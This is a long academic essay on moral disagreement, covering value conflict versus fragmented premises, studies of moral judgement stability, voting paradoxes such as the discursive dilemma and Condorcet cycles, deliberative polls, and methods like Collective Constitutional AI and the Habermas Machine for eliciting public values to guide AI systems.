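The ten societies therefore seem to share a consideration and differ in how much they use it, which looks more like value conflict than missing premises. Some of the difference could still be factual, because a listener who has rarely known anyone to pick up the wrong bag by accident may not believe the story.

Even a clear case of radical disagreement wouldn't settle which of the two diagnoses is right, because people can disagree without error under either.

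### Disagreement among philosophers

Realists usually attribute moral disagreement among the public to ignorance and bias. Sampson, in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*, considers disagreement among philosophers more troubling for realists, because people who have spent their careers on moral questions should know more of the relevant facts and have reflected more than most.

David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020 and found them split almost evenly between three families of moral theory, which put consequences, duties or virtues first. But about three-quarters of those asked said capital punishment is impermissible. Like the members of the American commission on research, the philosophers agreed far more about the verdict than about the theory behind it. Their agreement may reflect their politics rather than their expertise, since academic philosophers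 are further to the left than the public. Parfit, a realist, thought it too early to give up hope of agreement on theory, because people had practised secular moral philosophy for only a short time.

### Whether better information would end the disagreement

Some moral realists think that factual ignorance explains most moral disagreement. Richard Boyd wrote in 1988 that if people agreed about non-moral issues, almost all their disagreements about everyday moral issues would disappear. David Brink and Russ Shafer-Landau have made the claim more cautiously. Ralph Wedgwood applied it to Aristotle, who defended slavery because he believed that non-Greeks were so inferior in intelligence that they were better off as slaves. On Wedgwood's account, this belief was a factual mistake, and evidence available to any educated person has since refuted it.

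Smyth thinks this kind of explanation nearly always fails, partly because apparently factual claims often contain a hidden moral judgement. People on both sides of the abortion debate agree that it is wrong to kill a person, but disagree about whether a fetus is one. That disagreement involves a moral judgement, because people generally decide what to call a person according to what they think deserves protection. Smyth finds the same thing in the history of racism. In the twelfth century the French abbot Peter the Venerable wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could be human. He was addressing his Jewish readers directly, so he can't have thought that they were unable to follow an argument. He complained that they denied the divinity of Christ. He was right about that, but he made a moral mistake in thinking that it made them less than human.

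Smyth's other main objection is that people often find their reasons after reaching a verdict. Someone who says we should exterminate cockroaches because they spread disease is probably just disgusted by them, and would still want to exterminate them if they were harmless. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that most moral judgements work like this. Smyth supposes, for illustration, that gut feeling explains 75% of moral beliefs and beliefs about facts explain the other 25%. If two people disagree, the chance that both verdicts come from gut feeling is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. The chance that both come from beliefs about facts is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. Correcting the facts would be sure to remove the disagreement only in those cases.

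Smyth chose the 75% behind the 6% figure himself. The 6% also leaves out the 38% of cases where better information might still bring the two people together because one of them relies on facts. The calculation treats any two people who disagree as a random pair, but facts probably matter a great deal in some disputes, such as whether to allow a new pesticide, and hardly at all in others.

Haidt's evidence is also open to question. In his best-known interviews, he told people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception and come to no harm. Many condemned them, ran out of reasons and still didn't change their minds. But Edward Royzman and colleagues reported in 2015 that many people who hear this story don't believe that the siblings would come to no harm. If so, their condemnation may depend on a factual belief.

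The death penalty is Smyth's main modern example. He asks readers whether they would change sides if they learned that their opponents were right about deterrence, and expects that most would not. In a footnote he concedes that some beliefs about deterrence would move people, for instance that a single execution would prevent all future violent crime, so their judgements are non-basic in Sen's sense. But neither side believes anything so extreme, so the concession doesn't support explaining the actual dispute by factual disagreement. The Pew survey supports Smyth, since half of the death penalty's supporters did not say that it deters.

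Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice, took Boyd's side in 1972, when he wrote that Americans who knew the facts about the death penalty would reject it. Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar tested this a few years later by giving residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, essays about how the penalty worked. Support fell among those who read about its effects, but people who believed strongly in retribution were less likely to change their minds. So factual ignorance explained some of the disagreement in Amherst, though less than Marshall had expected.

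### Where arguments about AI risk part ways

Another way to find the source of a disagreement is to compare the arguments people give. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, did this with the Lex Fridman Podcast, an American programme of long interviews, many of them with scientists and technology executives. They wanted to know why some guests expect AI to be a disaster and others don't. Their method had five steps:

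1. They collected transcripts of 463 episodes, which was nearly every episode up to April 2025.
2. They used large language models, AI systems trained on text, to summarise what each guest had said about the effects of AI.
3. The models broke each argument down into a conclusion and its premises. They labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or an evaluation, and they filled in premises that the guest had left unstated but needed.
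4. The models sorted the 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and effects by topic, and marked each as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.
5. Within a topic, the models compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one and identified the first premise on which they parted.

Two models did the analysis separately, and a third compared their work and produced the final version. All three agreed at least 75% of the time.

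On whether AI might wipe out humanity, for example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that AI will improve gradually, which leaves time to make it safe, as engineers did with jet engines. Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, argued that nobody could adequately control a superintelligent system. The results for this topic were as follows:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises (%) | Share of first disagreements (%) |
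| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | 28 | 37 |
| Forecast | 15 | 27 |
| Current fact | 38 | 19 |
| Definition | 4 | 17 |
| Evaluation | 15 | 1 |

Guests often made evaluations, but these were almost never the first point on which opposing arguments differed. Most of the causal disputes were about whether people can design AI to behave as they want or whether it will develop in ways nobody can foresee. On employment, 59% of first disagreements were causal and none were evaluative. The guests mainly disagreed about whether the history of earlier technologies is a good guide to how AI will affect jobs. The employment result is less secure because it comes from comparing only seven optimistic conclusions with six pessimistic ones.

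These findings support Boyd's view for at least one public controversy, though it may be one of the easiest cases for his view. Nearly everybody thinks human extinction would be terrible, so people who disagree about the danger are likely to disagree about its probability. One would not expect the same result for abortion.

A more serious objection is that speakers seldom state their values. More than 90% of the evaluative premises were implicit, so the models had to infer them from the rest of the argument. In a pessimist's argument, the missing premise might be that human extinction is bad, which an optimist would also accept. But the two may disagree about how much risk of extinction is worth taking to cure diseases. If neither mentions this trade-off, nothing in the argument would lead the models to add it, and the value conflict will go unrecorded. Recording only the first disagreement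 can also hide value conflicts, because two people who disagree about a forecast may also disagree about values later in the argument.

The models themselves may have been biased in the same direction. In 2023, Koçak, Puranam and another colleague found that language models identified the source of a conflict nearly as well as people did, but too often attributed it to different beliefs about causes. If Smyth is right about how people find their reasons, the arguments guests give in an interview may also not be what convinced them. Truong and colleagues accept part of this point, since they claim to describe only the arguments people express, not everything they think.

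### The same question twice

Another way to test MacIntyre's account is to ask people the same moral question in different weeks. If their premises are fragments, their answers might depend on which fragment comes to mind, and so might change from week to week.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. They answered on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it". Six to eight days later, they judged the same dilemmas again, with different names for the characters. About half of the ratings had changed, and 14% had crossed from one side of the scale to the other. The share that crossed ranged from 8% to 20% across the six dilemmas. More than half of the participants changed sides on at least one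 dilemma.

Few of these people seem to have changed sides for a reason. Only 16% of the participants who came back for a third session said they had changed their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, and these participants accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Those who had reversed a judgement once were also more likely to reverse one again in the third session. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take this as further evidence against reasoned change, since a change made for a reason should last. But reversals were uncommon in the third session too, and at the odds they report, roughly two-thirds of the people who had changed sides would have kept their new view for another week. The researchers also acknowledge that people may take such questions less seriously in an online survey than in real life, and that some of the changes may be measurement errors.

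Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated their questions many more times. They were concerned that researchers who build AI systems to reflect people's moral views usually survey those people only once. In the larger of their two studies, 82 participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions of 60 pairs each over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order. The researchers measured how often each participant made the choice they made more often overall.

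The figure was at least 99% for the three easy pairs and between 86% and 88% for the three hard pairs. In one hard pair, the first patient had waited longer and looked after an elderly relative, while the second would gain ten more years of life. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time.

A score of 86% is well above the 59% or so that someone would average by tossing a coin for each of twenty choices, though it is less impressive than it sounds because the lowest possible score is 50%. The near-even split over these two patients therefore came mostly from people who disagreed with one another fairly consistently, and only partly from people who wavered. A single survey would have shown the same split but not where it came from.

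People answered less consistently on pairs they found difficult. Careless clicking can't explain much of this inconsistency, since they had to confirm every choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted statistical models to the answers from each session and found that models from different sessions made significantly different predictions. The researchers suggest that some people may change how they decide from one session to the next.

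This is the best sign of fragmented premises in either study. A participant might think about years of life on Monday and about fairness to those who have waited longest on Thursday, and have no idea how to combine the two. But a participant with a clear standard would also waver if the two patients came out nearly equal by that standard, or on a par, because a slight change in mood or attention would be enough to change the choice. We should expect hard choices and slow answers in both cases.

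### The same question in different words

MacIntyre thought that people take their premises from different moral vocabularies, which suggests that their answers should change more with the wording of a question than with when it is asked. Repeating a question in the same words may therefore be the wrong test of his claim.

People's choices can depend on wording. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people about a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. When they said that one programme would save 200 people, 72% of respondents preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they told another group that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% preferred it. But both descriptions count lives, so the experiment doesn't show that the respondents had two moral outlooks.

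A Swedish experiment by Lars Hall and colleagues (2012) comes closer. The researchers gave 160 people a survey of moral statements, then used a trick clipboard to reverse the meaning of two statements each person had already answered. When asked to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said. They evidently had premises available for both sides, as we would expect if MacIntyre were right. But some may just have wanted to seem consistent, and a person who understands both sides of a question can usually argue for either.

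Stable answers are no easier to interpret. Two people who give opposite answers every week for a year may rank the same goods differently, reason from different premises, as a Thomist and a utilitarian do, or hold fixed but different beliefs about deterrence. A person's answers can also be stable when her premises are fragments. She may always think about abortion in terms of rights and about war in terms of lives saved, and never notice that she has no way to connect them.

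A more direct test would ask each person about the same case twice, once in terms of rights and once in terms of welfare. If her answers differed, she would then be shown both. As with the woman in California, the useful evidence would be whether she can explain how they fit together. A person who found the options on a par might be unable to choose, but she could still explain how she had compared them.

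## What voting and averaging do with each kind of disagreement

A group can contradict itself even when each of its members is consistent. Suppose a committee of three has to decide whether the state should ban a new drug. The members agree that it should if two premises are true, and not otherwise. One premise is that the drug causes serious harm to the people who take it, and the other is that the state may forbid such harm. They answer as follows:

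| | It causes serious harm | The state may forbid such harm | Ban it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Majorities can accept both premises of an argument and reject the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. In a court, for example, most judges may find that there was a valid contract, and most may find that the defendant broke it, yet most may still find for the defendant. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that if a voting rule accepts every consistent set of individual answers, gives everyone equal influence and treats all propositions alike, it will sometimes produce collective answers that are inconsistent or incomplete.

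### Voting on premises or on verdicts

The committee bans the drug if it votes only on the premises and lets the verdict follow from them, but not if it votes only on the verdict.

Voting on the premises gives the committee reasons it can publish and apply to the next drug. But it produces a ban that two of the three members oppose, each with a coherent argument. It also rewards dishonesty. If B expects a ban, he can pretend to believe the drug is harmless, so that the first premise fails by two votes to one and he gets the verdict he wants. Voting on the verdict removes that incentive, but the committee then can't explain its decision, because no majority rejects either premise.

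If there is a right answer, the choice also affects how often the committee finds it. Suppose each member has a 70% chance of judging each premise correctly, and all these judgements are independent. The chances that the committee reaches the right verdict are then:

| Premises that are in fact true | Voting on premises (%) | Voting on the verdict (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 61 | 49 |
| One | 83 | 89 |
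| Neither | 95 | 98 |

Voting on the premises is more likely than voting on the verdict to approve a justified ban, but also more likely to approve an unjustified one. Members support a ban only if they accept both premises. When both are true and a member has a 70% chance of accepting each, the member has a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of supporting the ban.

This calculation assumes that voters are more likely to be right than wrong about both premises, which makes more sense for the first than for the second. Pharmacologists can study what the drug does to people, but whether the state may stop adults from harming themselves could be a value conflict between liberty and welfare. If so, a vote would show only whether more voters put liberty or welfare first. So the committee could ask experts about the first premise and vote on the second. The contradiction would disappear if the experts persuaded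 everyone, whichever answer they gave. If they convinced C that the drug causes serious harm, he would support the ban and it would pass two to one. If they convinced A and B that it doesn't, nobody would support the ban.

Fragmented premises are harder to notice. Voting on premises only makes sense if everyone accepts that these two premises decide the matter. D doubts that the drug causes serious harm and agrees that the state may forbid serious harm, but he wants a ban because he thinks intoxication is a sin. If D replaces C, majorities accept both premises and the ban, so the committee's answers look coherent, but only A believes the official argument for the ban. In MacIntyre's debate about abortion, the parties might not even agree on which premises to vote on.

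### Agreement for opposite reasons

Even a unanimous verdict can conceal disagreement about everything behind it. Suppose a town is considering a railway station. Ann, who owns a shop, would like the station to attract many newcomers and is confident that it will. Bob wants the town to stay quiet and is confident that it will. Otherwise he too would like a train to the city. The table shows what the station is worth to each of them:

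| | Value if newcomers come | Value if they don't | Probability that they come | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | +10 | −12 | 0.9 | +7.8 |
| Bob | −12 | +10 | 0.1 | +7.8 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | | |

Ann's expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 12 = 7.8, and Bob's is the same with the two outcomes reversed. Both vote for the station. But whichever outcome occurs, one will gain 10 and the other will lose 12. If their units are comparable, the town is certain to be worse off.

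Ann and Bob agree only because they disagree about the facts. Ann approves only if she puts the probability of newcomers above about 55%, and Bob only if he puts it below about 45%. No single probability could satisfy both, so if they believed the same forecast, they would no longer both approve. Better information would drive their verdicts apart in this case, although moral realists such as Boyd expect it to make people's verdicts converge.

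The French economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called such agreement *spurious unanimity*. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) used the idea against one of the least controversial principles in economics, the *Pareto principle*, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too.

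His main example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country think the bridge will bring a flood of goods and people that will sweep away their backward way of life, and they hope it does. The rest treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to add only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, and an international organisation is willing to pay for it. Mongin thought their unanimity gave the organisation no reason to do so. He argued roughly as follows:

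1. An observer who ranks one option above another on society's behalf needs reasons for doing so.
2. The bare fact that people prefer an option isn't such a reason, since they may just have a taste for it or may not have considered its effects.
3. An observer who follows the Pareto principle may use only people's preferences and their reasons for them.
4. If people's reasons conflict, the observer can't adopt all of them and has no principle for choosing between them.
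5. So unanimous preferences based on conflicting reasons don't oblige the observer to agree. They don't oblige the observer to disagree either.

The second step is open to doubt, because many people would say that a whole country's wish for a bridge is at least some reason to build it. Mongin partly allowed for this by distinguishing what people prefer from what they decide. He thought spurious agreement was a problem for democracy too, but not serious enough to undermine the idea that citizens may make their own laws. The people of the poor country can therefore be entitled to their bridge even if nobody can infer from their votes that it will be good for them.

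### When the facts are certain

Mongin thought unanimity could be spurious even if everyone knew what would happen. In another version of the example, the bridge is certain to destroy the traditional way of life and make life easier for the poor. The people he calls cynics welcome the loss of the traditional way of life but regret that the poor will be better off, because the poor may then demand a say in politics. The sentimentalists feel the opposite way about both effects. Each group thinks the effect it likes outweighs the one it dislikes, so both support the bridge. A vote on the bridge would not reveal this value conflict.

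His objection is less convincing here. Ann and Bob would stop agreeing if they learned what was going to happen, but the cynics and the sentimentalists already know and still agree. If conflicting reasons meant that their verdict carried no weight, the same would be true of many useful agreements on cases, such as those of the American commission on research. But this agreement, like those, could break down over a new proposal, such as a small ferry that would help the poor and leave the old way of life alone.

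Mongin considered restricting the Pareto principle to cases where people agree about both probabilities and values. He rejected this too, because an observer should sometimes reject even a unanimous judgement about probability. For example, Ann and Bob each draw a ball from an urn with 90 black balls and 10 white ones, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even, meaning none or two. Both say 10%, so averaging their answers gives 10%. But each would say 10% only after drawing a white ball, since the number is then even only if the other drew one too. Both must therefore have drawn white balls, so the true probability is 100%.

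Averaging their answers loses what each of them knows. If they had heard each other's answers before giving their final ones, both would have worked out the truth. This is a good reason to let people exchange information before anyone counts their votes, at least when they disagree about facts.

### Weighting moral theories by context

The Pareto principle can also fail when the opinions come from moral theories. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) consider how to build machines that respect the moral views of a divided population. On a standard approach, each moral theory scores every action, and the designer adds up the scores, weighting each theory by the share of people who favour it. Szabo and Modgil think a theory's weight should also depend on how reliable it is in the circumstances.

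In one example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save only one of two rooms. The left room holds scarce insulin that many diabetics may need if a military blockade continues, and the right room holds an unconscious patient. Act utilitarianism calculates the consequences of each action. Two-level utilitarianism uses a moral rule if it has one and calculates if it doesn't. Its rule about saving lives covers the patient, but it has no rule about medicine. The two theories start with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

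Because the robot has little computing power, its calculations are unreliable. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply a theory's weight by 0.1 wherever it has to calculate, and then rescale the weights for each room so that they add up to 1:

| | Left room: score | Left room: weight | Right room: score | Right room: weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
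| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

Both theories give the left room a higher score, but the right room gets the higher total. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen under a broad class of rules. They don't consider it a defect, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of a group reverses in the whole group. For example, women may have a higher admission rate than men in every department of a university but a lower rate overall, if a larger share of them apply to departments that reject most applicants.

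The point about reliability is sensible. Both theories support giving the insulin because of the same shaky prediction about the blockade, so their agreement counts for less than it seems. However, the arithmetic captures this poorly. Both theories require a calculation for the left room, so rescaling cancels the penalty and the left room's total stays at 2.2. The right room overtakes it only because most of the weight there moves to the theory with the higher scores. If act utilitarianism's scores for the rooms had been 3 and 2 instead of 1 and 0, which is the same preference by the same margin, the left room would have won by 3.4 to about 2.9. The result therefore depends on how the scores of different theories compare, and people with fragmented premises have no agreed way to compare them.

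### Majorities that go in circles

Suppose people only rank the options, without saying how much better one is than another. A parliament has three proposals on assisted dying. L would let doctors help any adult who asks to die, M would limit this help to patients who are already dying, and R would forbid it. Three members rank the proposals as follows:

- First member: L, M, R
- Second member: M, R, L
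- Third member: R, L, M

The first and third members prefer L to M, the first and second prefer M to R, and the second and third prefer R to L. Majorities therefore prefer L to M, M to R and R to L, forming a *majority cycle*. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. Whichever proposal the parliament adopts, a majority would prefer another. If the chair puts L against M and then the winner against R, R wins. Starting with M against R makes L the final winner, and starting with R against L makes it M.

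Nothing is wrong with any of the three rankings. The third member may think that doctors should never help people to die, but that if the law allows this, it should treat everyone alike and not imply that the lives of dying patients matter less. If this member ranked the proposals R, M, L instead, M would beat each of the others two votes to one, whatever the order of voting.

If three people rank three options at random, they produce a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or about 6%. The probability rises with the number of people and options. Real rankings aren't random, and several researchers have argued that cycles are rare in practice, though others dispute this.

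In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty isn't confined to majority voting. When there are three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

1. It works for any rankings that people might have.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
3. How it ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.
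4. No single person's preferences always prevail.
5. It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.

The political scientist William Riker concluded in 1982 that vote results have no clear meaning as an expression of the will of the people. He relied partly on Arrow's theorem, which covers only voting rules based on rankings. If people could report how strongly they felt on a common scale, adding up their scores would never produce a cycle. But such a scale may be hard to construct even for people who share values, and people with fragmented premises may not have one even for themselves.

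### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

Another way out is to give up the first condition, because people who understand a question in similar ways may never produce the troublesome rankings. In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black showed that cycles can't occur if everyone's ranking is *single-peaked*. This means that the options can be put in one line for everybody, so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. If the number of voters is odd, the middle voter's favourite then beats every other option.

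The three proposals on assisted dying run from permissive to restrictive, so someone whose favourite is at one end should rank the other end last. The third member's original ranking, R, L, M, breaks this pattern and produces the cycle. His second ranking, R, M, L, fits the pattern, and M wins because it is the middle voter's favourite.

List argued that discussion can produce such a line through *meta-agreement*, which is agreement on what a dispute is about, or on which dimension the options differ, without agreement on which option is best. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, illustrate the process with energy policy:

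1. People come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment.
2. They learn where each option belongs on that line. Coal is cheap and dirty, gas is cleaner and dearer, and wind is the cleanest and dearest.
3. Each person picks a favourite and ranks the rest by their distance from it. Someone who cares most about the environment ranks wind first, gas second and coal last.

In many countries, wind power has since become cheaper than power from new coal plants. The second step would no longer produce this line there, because wind would be both cheap and clean.

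### Evidence from deliberative polls

List and colleagues tested this idea with nine *deliberative polls*. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing materials. The participants spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts, then answer the same questions again. The nine polls covered 13 issues, most about electricity in Texas.

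For each issue, the researchers found the line that suited the most participants, and calculated the share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along it. On average the share was about 51% before the weekend and 61% after it, a rise of 0.101 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rise depended on how much public attention an issue had already received:

| Prior public attention | Issues | Average change |
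| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Six on Texas electricity policies, one on sharing tax revenue around New Haven | +0.141 |
| Moderate | Three on the goals of Texas electricity policy | +0.116 |
| High | New Haven's airport, Australia's head of state, the British monarchy | −0.006 |

The largest change was on tax sharing in New Haven, where the number of participants who fitted the best line rose from 68 to 106 out of 132. The four options had a natural order, from full local control to compulsory sharing.

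Participants' rankings became more orderly while their favourites generally became slightly more varied, as List's theory would allow. Agreement on first choices, measured as roughly the chance that two participants picked at random would have the same favourite, fell by 0.046 on average and rose on only four of the 13 issues.

Discussion itself seems to have caused much of the change, at least in New Haven. Half of the participants there discussed the airport before tax sharing, and the others did the reverse. In both groups, most or all of the rise on tax sharing came during the part of the weekend when they discussed it.

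But people can have single-peaked rankings without thinking about the issue in the same way, for example if they copy politicians they trust. To examine this, List and colleagues divided participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end. The share with single-peaked rankings rose by 0.147 among the better informed and 0.052 among the rest. This suggests that learning played a part, although the two groups may have differed in education or interest in politics too.

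The lack of change on the prominent issues matters most for moral disputes. The figures don't give much support to List and colleagues' suggestion that rankings on these issues had less room to improve because people had already discussed them. With three options and no ties, at least two-thirds of any group must fit some line, so the lowest possible score is 0.67. The British rankings scored 0.65 both before and after the weekend of discussion (ties can push the score slightly below the minimum), so they had plenty of room to improve but didn't. On a scale where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 is a perfect fit, the three prominent issues started at about 0.27, hardly higher than the 0.23 for the obscure ones.

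The better-informed participants improved on all three prominent issues, by 0.081 on average, but the less informed participants' scores fell by 0.106. None of the polls was about abortion, war or punishment. Most people already have opinions about those subjects, which makes them more like the British monarchy than New Haven's tax revenue.

### What a shared dimension requires

Supporters of meta-agreement say it is easier to reach than agreement on the best option and more respectful of people's differences. Ottonelli and Porello (2012) dispute both claims in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*. They divide meta-agreement into three parts: agreement on the relevant values (normative), agreement on where each option belongs (factual), and everyone ranking the options accordingly (rational).

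The normative part requires more than one shared value. If everyone thought only fairness mattered and agreed on which options were fairest, they would all rank the options identically. To disagree along a shared line, people must agree that the dispute is about two opposed values, such as fairness and productivity. They must also mean the same things by those words, and ranking the options from most to least fair must give exactly the reverse of ranking them from most to least productive. Finally, people must agree on what each option would do, though many political disputes are about this.

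Agreement on the best option can require much less. In one of Ottonelli and Porello's examples, feminists who support abortion rights but think certain abortion practices are unsafe join opponents of abortion in backing a ban on those practices. Ottonelli and Porello consider this a form of agreement that allows for different outlooks. Mongin would call it spurious. The agreement would probably end if the practices became safe.

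They also object that meta-agreement makes people who don't fit the line look irrational. The third member of the parliament, for example, ranks the proposals R, L, M. This would seem absurd to someone who assumed the dispute was about how permissive the law should be, but it makes sense for a person who also cares about treating patients alike. Pressing him to rank the proposals R, M, L would remove the cycle by leaving out one of his values.

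This criticism weakens the interpretation of the deliberative polls more than their results. List and colleagues never claimed that participants reached complete meta-agreement, and even a partial move towards single-peaked rankings makes cycles less likely. But the measure can't show whether two people whose rankings fit the same line understand that line in the same way.

### Whether fragments produce cycles

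A missing shared dimension sounds much like what MacIntyre described, since people with incommensurable premises can't agree on which considerations should decide their dispute. One might therefore look for fragmented premises by looking for cycles, or for rankings that fit no single line. His own example of abortion shows why this won't work. Suppose L allows abortion throughout pregnancy, M allows it only in the early months, and R forbids it. MacIntyre's three speakers might rank these laws as follows:

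- The follower of Locke, who argues from a woman's right over her body: L, M, R
- The follower of Kant, who thinks abortion generally wrong but does not insist on outlawing it: M, L, R
- The follower of Aquinas, who thinks it the killing of an innocent: R, M, L

All three rankings are single-peaked along the line from permissive to restrictive. M beats each of the other laws by two votes to one. A parliament of such people would therefore have a stable majority for a compromise, even though MacIntyre thought they shared no standard for weighing their premises.

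Cycles can also occur without any fragmentation. Suppose three officials agree that an electricity plan should be cheap, clean and reliable. They also agree that plan X is the cheapest, followed by Y and Z, that Y is the cleanest, followed by Z and X, and that Z is the most reliable, followed by X and Y. One official puts cost first, another cleanliness and the third reliability, and each ranks the plans accordingly. Two of the three then prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The cycle comes entirely from value conflict, since the officials share every premise and agree on every fact.

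Ottonelli and Porello's normative condition is closer to MacIntyre's concern. A line between two values represents a trade-off, and each person's favourite point is where they think the balance is right. The follower of Aquinas has a place on the line from permissive to restrictive laws, but he didn't choose it by weighing life against freedom, because he doesn't think an innocent life can be traded for anything. Someone who had weighed the two and put life first could still cast the same vote.

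## Methods of asking many people about their values

To tell apart people who cast the same vote for different reasons, one has to collect more than votes. Many recent attempts have come from AI researchers who want chatbots to reflect the public's values as well as those of the companies that build them. Three of their methods collect quite different things:

| Method | What people provide | What happens to disagreement | What the method assumes |
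| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collective Constitutional AI (Anthropic, 2023) | Votes on short statements | Disputed statements drop out | People who accept the same words mean roughly the same thing |
| The Habermas Machine (Google DeepMind, 2024) | Written opinions and criticisms of a draft | A language model looks for wording that the group will accept | People can accept a statement without sharing reasons for it |
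| Moral Graph Elicitation (Meaning Alignment Institute, 2024) | Interviews about how they make choices | Participants judge whether one value improves on another | Most conflicts come from slogans or from ignoring context |

The language models in these trials are now old, so the results are a poor guide to what current AI systems can do. But a better model would not change each method's assumptions about disagreement.

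### Votes on short statements

Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method of training a language model on a written list of principles, called a constitution. During training, a second model compares two possible answers to a question and picks the one that better fits a principle. Anthropic's employees had drawn up the first constitution themselves. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes an attempt to get one from the public, and Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, give the details:

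1. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who had read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family.
2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to begin with. Participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes.
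3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275.
4. Polis, the voting software, sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted.
5. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. They kept statements that scored at least 0.723 and turned them into 75 principles.

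A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other accepted would score 0.72, just below the threshold. The researchers chose this threshold only so that the public constitution would contain as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process a kind of majority rule, but it is stricter, because a statement can't reach a score of 0.723 unless at least 72.3% of each group agree with it. However, it only protects minorities that appear as one of the groups. If a tenth of each group objects to a statement, it scores 0.81 and passes, however strongly those people feel.

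Two failed statements are more informative than most that passed. One would have the AI put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other would have it put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won enough support across the two groups, yet the public constitution includes one principle favouring the common good and another favouring human autonomy. Participants seem to have agreed that both goods matter but not on which comes first, as we would expect from value conflict. Some may also have thought that the order depends on the case. The constitution doesn't rank the two goods, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

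They also suggest that the generally high level of agreement could help public participation "transcend partisan divides". This seems optimistic, because much of what people agreed on was vague. For example, one principle asks for the response with "the most good qualities".

Participants voted without seeing what a principle would do in practice. One principle that passed favours the response that is "least scary". When asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the participants' principles declined, while a model trained on Anthropic's own principles wrote one. People who voted for the "least scary" principle may not have been thinking of requests for scary stories.

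The two models did about equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. These results don't show that a model follows its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated whether a model trained in this way follows any particular principle.

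### Statements drafted for a group

A mediator can write a new statement for people to accept instead of looking for an existing one. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system that does this, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It worked with small groups in the United Kingdom on subjects such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. Each member writes an opinion. One language model drafts several possible group statements, and another predicts how far each member would endorse each draft. The members criticise the top-ranked draft, and the system revises it.

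In experiments with 5,734 people, Tessler and colleagues found that participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer and less biased. The preference was modest, at just over 56%. Participants' views tended to converge during the process, and the revised statements included criticisms from the minority.

The method doesn't require people to share premises. Members of a group might sincerely endorse the statement that immigration should be fair, controlled and humane, and still split once a government proposed a number of visas. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the system also doesn't inform participants, so the system can't correct the factual errors behind some agreements and disagreements.

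Critics have objected to the aim of maximising agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought people should steer a discussion towards consensus, so a system with that aim may conflict with the kind of deliberation he defended. Palomo Hernández adds that choosing what to maximise already means taking a view of what deliberation is for.

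The system's designers answered some of this in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). They define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which need not be what those people deeply believe. They also suggest that a statement could record that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. Such a statement would be more useful to anyone collecting values, because it would show where the agreement stops.

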